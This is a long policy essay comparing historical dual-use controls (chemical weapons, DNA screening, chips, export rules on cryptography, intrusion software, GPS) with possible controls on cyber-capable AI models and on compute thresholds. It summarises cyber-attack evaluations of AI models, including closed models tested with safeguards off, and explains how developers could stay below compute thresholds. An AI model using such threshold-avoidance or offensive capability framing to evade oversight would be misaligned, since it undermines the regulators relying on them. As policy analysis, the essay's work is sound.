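Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War, but it is not on any of the convention's schedules. Suppose a town's waterworks keeps five tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water. The stock is not a chemical weapon, because its purpose is peaceful and the quantity matches the town's needs. The convention's declaration rules do not cover it either. If a militia takes one cylinder to release over a neighbouring village, that cylinder is a chemical weapon, although its contents have not changed. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* applies the same test to the suspected chlorine attack on Douma, in Syria.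 If the waterworks orders fifty times what the town could use, the quantity alone is a reason to ask questions.

The criterion makes the militia's plan illegal, but neither it nor routine inspections would reveal the plan. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, routine inspections are "cooperative events" in which inspectors check declarations and do not investigate. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Iraq. To address this, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member country, declared or not. The inspected country gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The UK guide reports that no country had requested one, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation.

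By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But Syria's declaration had so many gaps and inconsistencies that the OPCW set up a team to resolve them, according to Australia's foreign ministry. Members later voted to suspend some of Syria's rights under the convention, the OPCW reports.

A chemical's intended use is easier to police when few companies make the chemical. Thiodiglycol is used to make ink, textile dyes and mustard gas. In the 1980s, traders shipped it to the Middle East through Greece, Pakistan and Singapore to hide its destination, JTA reported in *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*. Customs agents in Baltimore looked for Maryland companies that made it and found only one, Alcolac. They watched its exports and in April 1988 learned of a 120-ton shipment at the port, according to the Los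 Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*. After the sting that followed, Iran received water instead of thiodiglycol. Four years earlier, Customs had stopped pursuing a similar tip because Alcolac denied the sale and nobody could prove it had happened.

A general purpose criterion would suit cyber-capable models in one respect, because it could forbid attacking a hospital without forbidding the search for flaws in its software. The quantity test can rule out medical research as the purpose of ten tonnes of sarin, but it would not help much with models, because one copy is enough for either a defender or an attacker.

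### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence, written as a string of letters, to a company that makes and ships the molecule. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin this way. Companies can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and screen the customer by checking who is buying and why.

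Gene-synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also defined dual-use foundation models, then tied screening to research funding. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), federally funded researchers would have to buy only from companies that screened. According to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, those companies would have to attest that they checked sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records.

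Under the federal funding condition, companies had to screen orders if they wanted to sell to many laboratories, although no law required every company to screen. Buyers without federal funding could still go to a company that did not screen. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to extend the requirement to these buyers and to write the funding condition into law.

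The condition was easy to undo. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reports the Congressional Research Service's finding that the office had done neither as of July 2026. A government page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still promised a new version in September. Under the old framework, a further stage of screening was due to start on October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guidance for companies. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. For now, US screening is largely voluntary for companies.

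Gene-synthesis screening is the closest of the three regimes to hosted AI, because the customer sends text that the supplier can read before doing the work. Screening is easier for a DNA company, which can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, whereas a request to find a flaw in PrintDesk looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. The framework also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA itself. A laboratory that owns one doesn't have to send its orders to an outside company, much as the user of an open-weight model doesn't have to send requests to a host.

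### Which conditions carry over to AI

Nuclear, chemical and gene-synthesis controls relied on different combinations of scarce material, few suppliers, production that outsiders could detect, and a benefit for those who complied. Gene synthesis had the weakest combination, because DNA is not scarce and the benefit depended on an executive order.

| | Model weights | Advanced AI chips | Hosted access |
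| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce material | No, copying costs almost nothing | Yes | Partly, since every request uses the host's computers |
| Few suppliers | Only until someone publishes comparable weights | Yes | For the best models |
| Detectable | Large training runs perhaps, copying no | Large data centres yes, single chips hardly | The host sees requests but often not their purpose |
| Benefit for compliance | Yes, but nobody can take it back | Yes, more chips | Yes, and the host can withdraw it |

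Hosted access does fairly well here, although a foreign government has to trust the host and the host's government. Weights do badly on almost every row, so supporters of strict control have concentrated on chips.

### The comparison between chips and uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that both are hard to make and that computing power largely determines what an AI model can do, as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The chip supply chain may be even narrower than the nuclear one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. It considers chips easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them, such as a list of the other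 chips each one may connect to.

Governments could also offer access to chips in exchange for safeguards, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that accept safeguards and track their chips could buy large numbers of them. Members would restrict large exports to all other countries.

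The comparison between chips and uranium has a basic flaw, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that chips do the processing, while uranium is the material being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant's product is scarce, and each new bomb needs more of it, but the product of a training run is a file that its owner can copy as often as they like without using the training chips again.

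Chips also have no stable "significant quantity". Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That figure excludes training, but an attacker only needs to run a model. An inspector looking for large data centres would probably not notice an attacker running a copy of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose typical Zero Energy run cost only $168.

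Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material, because they are not radioactive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts much of the nuclear parallel, including the concentrated supply chain, but lists this difference among the parallel's limits. Smugglers have already taken advantage of it. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department shut it down. Built-in controls might help with future chips, but the chips already in use will run for years, most of them without such controls.

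The claim is therefore about half right. Chips are AI's best physical control point, and restricting them can plausibly slow a country or company that wants to train the next frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats the spread of weights as a reason to set up controls before weights are widely available, since the nuclear rules took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises. Once a cyber-capable model's weights are public, restricting chips comes too late to keep the model from most well-equipped attackers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Gomes finds a closer parallel in encryption, which governments failed to contain in the 1990s because people could copy the code.

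## Controls on cryptography, hacking tools and satellite navigation

Encryption programs and hacking tools, like model weights, are easy to copy. A satellite navigation signal is more like a hosted model, since people all over the world depend on it and one government can degrade it or switch it off. The United States has tried to restrict all three, with mixed results, though people often conclude from these attempts that controls on software always fail.

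### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War its buyers were nearly all military, and the United States classed it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how this classification affected exports once banks and businesses wanted encryption too. Every export needed its own licence, which could take months and had to name the final customer, although companies that sold through resellers often did not know who that was. Officials could refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere, whereas for dual-use goods they had to take foreign suppliers into account.

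The government first tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, but a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as the military's. Strength depends largely on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, agreed to streamline exports of some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could crack a message in a month or so. The government's own standard for unclassified information used 56 bits, which made trying every key about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work.

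Even 40-bit encryption hampered large-scale eavesdropping, because an interception system has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each message. But a company protecting a single product plan needed encryption that would hold for more than a month.

The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one, so companies often left strong encryption out altogether. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

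In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would give users strong encryption, with 80-bit keys, but let investigators read their messages. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between them. Few people bought the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the data that led investigators to the right key, and so use the chip's encryption without giving investigators access.

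The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit. A grand jury investigated for over a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. Officials maintained that they could control electronic source code but did not claim the same about printed code.

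Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish its code electronically. In May 1999, Judge Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority of a federal appeals panel, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs, because they gave officials "boundless discretion" and applicants too few procedural safeguards. That September, an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The government issued new export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein therefore left no binding ruling, although people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. In 2000, another appeals court did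 hold, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000, and key length was no longer a major factor. A company could export a widely sold product after a one-time review, which the government was supposed to finish within thirty days. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. Anyone posting open-source code only had to notify the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to license. The US military also wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but the old export rules discouraged companies from making them secure enough.

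### How export keys caused flaws in 2015

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method. In the 1990s, designers included "export" methods so that an American website could still connect to a browser sold abroad. One of these used RSA, a common way to exchange keys, with RSA keys of at most 512 bits. RSA keys have to be longer than the ones described above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. Hardly anyone needed the export methods after 2000, but many websites still accepted them.

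In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which took advantage of this:

1. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wifi, changes the browser's opening message into a request for an export RSA key.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit key, signed to show that it is genuine.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but a bug in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept it.
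4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which took several hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many websites reused the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could do this in advance and then read or alter the traffic.

About a third of websites with trusted certificates accepted export keys, including the NSA's own public site.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, did much the same to Diffie–Hellman, another way to agree on a key. The website's signature did not cover the choice of method, so even a browser without a programming mistake could not tell that someone had changed it. Most affected websites also shared the same few prime numbers. After about a week of computing on one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Roughly 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

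In both attacks, the browser and the website supported strong encryption. So fifteen years after the government relaxed the export rules, they endangered people whose encryption they were never meant to weaken. The maintainers are partly to blame, because they could have removed the export methods at any time during those years. For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be to give foreign defenders a weaker model. American companies run a lot of software that foreigners maintain, so flaws that the weaker model missed would affect those companies too.

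### Reviewing papers in 1981 and pausing research in 2026

Export licences could restrict cryptographic products, but the NSA also worried about the publication of research. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a 1977 letter warning an engineers' association that papers at its symposium might violate arms-export law. The writer was an NSA employee, although the agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the work. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a Stanford group that included Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, consulted the university's lawyers and presented its work anyway. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, who faced a $10,000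 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Protests led the government to withdraw the order.

A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then designed a milder system. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not clearly assess the need for secrecy. Instead, the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal.

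By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two, and the two sides reached an agreement on both. This is a good record, but it covers only submitted papers, and an author who expected trouble could withhold one. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. An advisory committee of the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. A later law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed.

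Wallerstein gives reasons to doubt that the arrangement would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work unusually well. Even so, the agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that secure the internet. No paper accompanied the statement. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could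 with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether every lab agreed.

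| | Review of papers from 1981 | Reported request of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it would hold back | Finished papers | The research itself |
| Who takes part | A few dozen researchers, mostly academics | A few companies |
| Explanation | As much as the NSA felt able to give | None in public |
| Appeal | Committee of five | None known |
| Known to the public | From the start | Only through the press |

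The joint statement does not mention the request or announce a pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the statement appears to confirm that the tests continue. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. So they have accepted secrecy about the results, which was the NSA's main aim in 1981, but have not publicly agreed to stop looking for more weaknesses.

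*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the same distinction. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, published the essay the day after the Times report. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs.

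Her argument is strong against a long pause, and would be especially strong against one covering all cryptography, because researchers also need to attack the replacements. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a post on the blog thezvi, the main attack beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. That is useful to know before the internet moves to those standards.

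Her argument is weaker against a short pause or the small team. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work, in which case it wouldn't need to make the discovery independently. Giving fewer people access would reduce that risk. A pause of a few months might also help if companies used it to move to post-quantum cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete for their own systems in the first half of 2027.

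### The control on intrusion software

In 2012 researchers traced spyware made by European companies to governments that were using it against dissidents. The following year, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. They defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. To qualify, the software must also extract or change data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

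Most exploits, including the one for PrintDesk, work by changing a program's path. The drafters knew that defenders write exploits too, so they left intrusion software itself uncontrolled and listed the products that generate, deliver or communicate with it. But they also listed the "technology" for developing intrusion software, meaning the technical information needed to develop it.

This covered much ordinary defensive work. Suppose a researcher in Texas had found the PrintDesk flaw and sent the maintainers in Germany a detailed account of how to exploit it. The researcher would arguably have exported controlled technology. Explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague at the next desk could have been a deemed export, the US term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country. Published information was exempt, so the researcher could have posted the whole attack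 online without a licence but might have needed one to warn the maintainers privately.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and set a policy of denying licences for products with zero-day exploit capabilities. Google objected that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of licences. The department dropped the draft after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and in 2016 the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry.

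In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. They also narrowed the entry's wording from software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to software for its "command and control". The United States adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed items to most buyers in most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover exports to embargoed countries or to many government buyers in countries of concern, such as China. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

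The US took eight years after the 2013 Wassenaar entry to adopt a rule that defenders could accept. The entry tried to identify dangerous tools mainly by what they did, but exploits do the same thing for attackers and defenders. The exception in the US rule works better because it depends on the buyer and the purpose, which a seller can at least investigate. A seller of hosted models can investigate these too, but someone who publishes weights has no list of buyers to check.

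### Blacklists and diplomacy against spyware

Even the original entry had some effect on the companies that prompted it. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, and required individual licences for sales outside the EU. German prosecutors investigated the company behind FinFisher for exporting spyware to Turkey without a licence. It became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four of its former managers in 2023.

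But companies can avoid one country's restrictions by setting up subsidiaries in another. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors do this systematically. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council sees the same weakness in controls on AI, because a restricted Chinese parent company can legally buy access to American models through a subsidiary in Singapore.

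The United States also acted against particular companies. In November 2021 it put Israel's NSO Group, maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37 that month. NSO, already heavily in debt, struggled to raise new funds. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. A 2023 executive order barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a risk to national security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Predator, a rival product.

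These measures drove customers and investors away from the companies but did not end the trade. The security firm Recorded Future saw Predator's known infrastructure shrink after the sanctions, then found new infrastructure within months. NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had taken control of the company. Diplomacy has had less measurable effect. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, produced a voluntary code of practice for governments in 2025. More than twenty countries, not including Israel, endorsed it.

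Blacklisting had this much effect because spyware is partly a service. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware uses, so customers need a vendor with the staff and money to find new ones. A government that downloads an open-weight model depends much less on its developer.

### Satellite navigation and the risk of denial

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), and for most of the 1990s it deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, the satellites added errors that could put a civilian receiver off by about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors.

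The degradation caused problems for the United States too. During the 1991 Gulf War the military turned it off because American troops, short of military receivers, were carrying civilian ones. Civilian users also got around it with ground stations at known locations, which measured the error in the satellite signals and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard spent government money running such a service for ships, removing errors that the military had added.

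President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals on May 1, 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. But he also stressed that the United States could still deny the signal to a region when its security was threatened.

European governments were by then planning their own system, Galileo, partly because they did not want to depend on a signal that a foreign military controlled. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object. EU ministers approved the project a few months later. In 2007, when Europe was already committed to Galileo, the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo began its first services in 2016.

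China and India also built their own systems. Indian accounts often trace theirs to the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, when the United States is said to have refused GPS data. Chinese accounts cite missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996. Both stories are hard to verify, and China's programme began before 1996. Prestige and industrial policy also mattered, particularly in Europe. But fear of losing access to GPS was a stated reason for Galileo, even though the United States had never threatened to cut off its European allies.

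Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy when the US government's June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The GPS case suggests that a quick reversal will not fully reassure them. It is less clear that they can respond as Europe did, by building their own system. A navigation system stays good enough for years, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times a year. They also note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Allies are therefore more likely to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which they can adopt at once. That could be worse for the United States than Galileo was.

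### Whether software controls fail

The case that export controls fail rests mainly on encryption in the 1990s. Schneier (1999) recalls in *International Cryptography* that the US government first claimed no encryption products were available abroad. When studies found hundreds, it claimed they were all inferior, which Schneier dismisses as "nonsense". By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

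Yet Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, conclude that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. They were meant to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and as late as 2000 encryption protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. The controls weren't the only reason, because encryption was also hard to build into products and of little use until many people had it. But they clearly delayed its adoption, even though they didn't stop research or the publication of algorithms. They only had to influence what a few large American companies built into the products that most people bought.

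A government can influence hosted models in the same way, through a few large companies. Most attackers will use whatever is cheap and easy to get, as most email users did in 1995. Open-weight models are closer to PGP, though a company such as Moonshot AI is easier to find than a loose group of volunteers, and its own government can restrict it.

The claim that foreign products are inferior also has more support this time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026, on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the open-weight model Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on about twenty. They describe the gap as narrowing. A control that keeps the best models from attackers could therefore delay their access to this capability, though probably for much less than forty years.

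Delaying the spread of cyber-capable models is also less valuable than delaying encryption was. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it benefited from every year without widespread encryption. Delaying cyber-capable models helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws, and many of them will need the same models to do that.

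## Thresholds that decide which models are covered

A government that wants to keep models with the strongest cyber capabilities from attackers must define which models it means, and the case for weapons-style control depends on lawmakers being able to do so. Officials could classify encryption by the number of bits in a key. Nobody has found an equally simple measure of how well a model breaks into computers, so most laws rely on proxies such as the amount of computing used in training, the number of parameters or the developer's revenue. Other rules are based on attempts to measure the ability directly.

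| Threshold | Example | When the developer knows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations (California, New York) | Before training | Smaller models that are good at hacking |
| Parameter count | At least 2 trillion (China's draft) | Before training | Compact models with long or careful training |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
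| Developer size | Revenue above $500 million (California, New York) | From last year's accounts | Well-funded newcomers with few sales |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses revenue only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. The law counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates, so a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a leading model and still fall below the revenue threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered such a company because it counted spending on computing instead. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. New York has since switched to California's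 revenue test.

### Counting training operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting a model's weights. For large language models, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

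Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under 10^26, the most common threshold. With 42 trillion tokens, the total is 1.008 × 10^26, just over it. The additional 5% of text would hardly change what the model can do, but would make it a "frontier model" under California law. Every numerical limit has this problem, but it matters more here because the developer chooses both N and D before training and can stop at 41 trillion tokens.

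"Mixture of experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula has to be the number in use. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion for each token, so it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need only 7 trillion.

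Chinese developers are short of computing power and often use this design. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that a count of operations makes their models look weaker than they are, and that total parameters are a much better proxy for the Chinese frontier. Parameters are also easier to check, since anyone with the weights can count them, whereas outsiders have to estimate training compute. But developers choose the number of parameters too, and could release a model with just under 2 trillion.

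### Gaining ability without crossing the threshold

A developer can make a model better at hacking without using much training compute, for example by distilling a stronger model into it. A student model with 30 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the 10^26 threshold, even if its teacher used far more than the threshold. California's definition counts the compute used to train the student and to change it later, but has no provision for adding the compute used to train the teacher.

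The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise that followed left out the distillation clause.

Later training is a smaller gap, because California and New York both count it toward the threshold. Cooley warns that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) could push a model over. But the model in the example could receive another 3 × 10^24 operations of practice at hacking and still total 9.9 × 10^25. A developer that starts with a model of 2 × 10^25 operations could add three times that amount in later training and stay below the threshold. The definition counts all training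 operations equally, whether or not they teach the model to hack.

None of these compute thresholds counts the computing used to run a finished model. A user can let a model reason for longer, run many copies or retry after a failure, all without changing the weights. AISI says OpenAI's models might have got further in its tests with a larger computing budget for running them.

Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, is evidence that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can carry out a long cyberattack. ChinaTalk reports that, as of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed that threshold, and that those with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Yet in the joint British and American test in July, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models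 succeeded six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the attack would take a human expert about twenty hours.

One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate a success rate reliably. But if the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10), and one who tries 22 times has a 90% chance. Repeated attempts on one company would probably do worse than this, because defenders might notice after the first few failures, but an attacker could also try 22 different companies.

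### The history of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined dual-use foundation models mainly by what they could do. To give companies a rule they could apply immediately, it required them to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order did not explain this number, but it told the department to update the conditions regularly. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters therefore recognised that different dangers may need different thresholds, but they set no separate one for hacking.

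The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a Commerce Department rule of January 2025, gives the fullest explanation for using training compute as a threshold. It created an export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that performance rises with compute when the model's architecture stays the same. Developers also set a compute budget at the outset, so they would know early whether the rule applied to them.

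The bureau chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controls on them would have been ineffective. Government experts also agreed that the next generation, at about 10^26, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. These reasons were sensible at the time, but they put the threshold at the upper limit of early 2025 models, and the rule includes no measurements showing that hacking ability changes much at that point.

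The rule's threshold could also rise as open-weight models improved. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, as judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If someone published the weights of a model as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would rise to that level. This took account of substitutes, but the threshold could not fall below 10^26 operations, so the rule could not cover a dangerous model trained with less. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying.

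SB 53, signed that September, kept the number without explaining it. The California Legislature said it wanted the law to keep pace with frontier models without burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that those companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future and might need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes.

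New York's amended act, signed in March 2026, took its definition of covered models almost word for word from California's. New York's original act had required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, except for distilled models. The amendment kept the 10^26 threshold but changed nearly everything else in the definition to match California's.

China's draft export list of October 2026 uses 10^26 as one of three tests for a large model's core technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, confirms that meeting any one of them could be enough, though the list is still a draft. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. By then the United States had withdrawn both federal rules that used the number, so the remaining precedents were mainly the two state laws.

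The other two tests fit Chinese models better. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have at least 2 trillion parameters, although none is known to have reached 10^26 operations. The parameter limit may soon cover much of the industry, since The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third test covers models in the global top ten on public evaluations of performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency. The top ten changes as models improve, so the threshold does not need to be amended. But rankings often disagree, the draft does not say which to use, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone.

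The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. The act treats compute as one approximation of capability, and lets the European Commission change the threshold or designate models below it on other grounds. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The largest Chinese models are above the EU threshold but well below the American one. The lower threshold therefore misses fewer capable models, but covers more that are poor at hacking.

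Of the five texts that used the 10^26 threshold, only the January 2025 rule gave a detailed reason for it, and that reason depended on which models existed at the time. None of the three later texts tested the threshold against what smaller models could do. California's first review may be the first to do so.

### Levels that developers set for themselves

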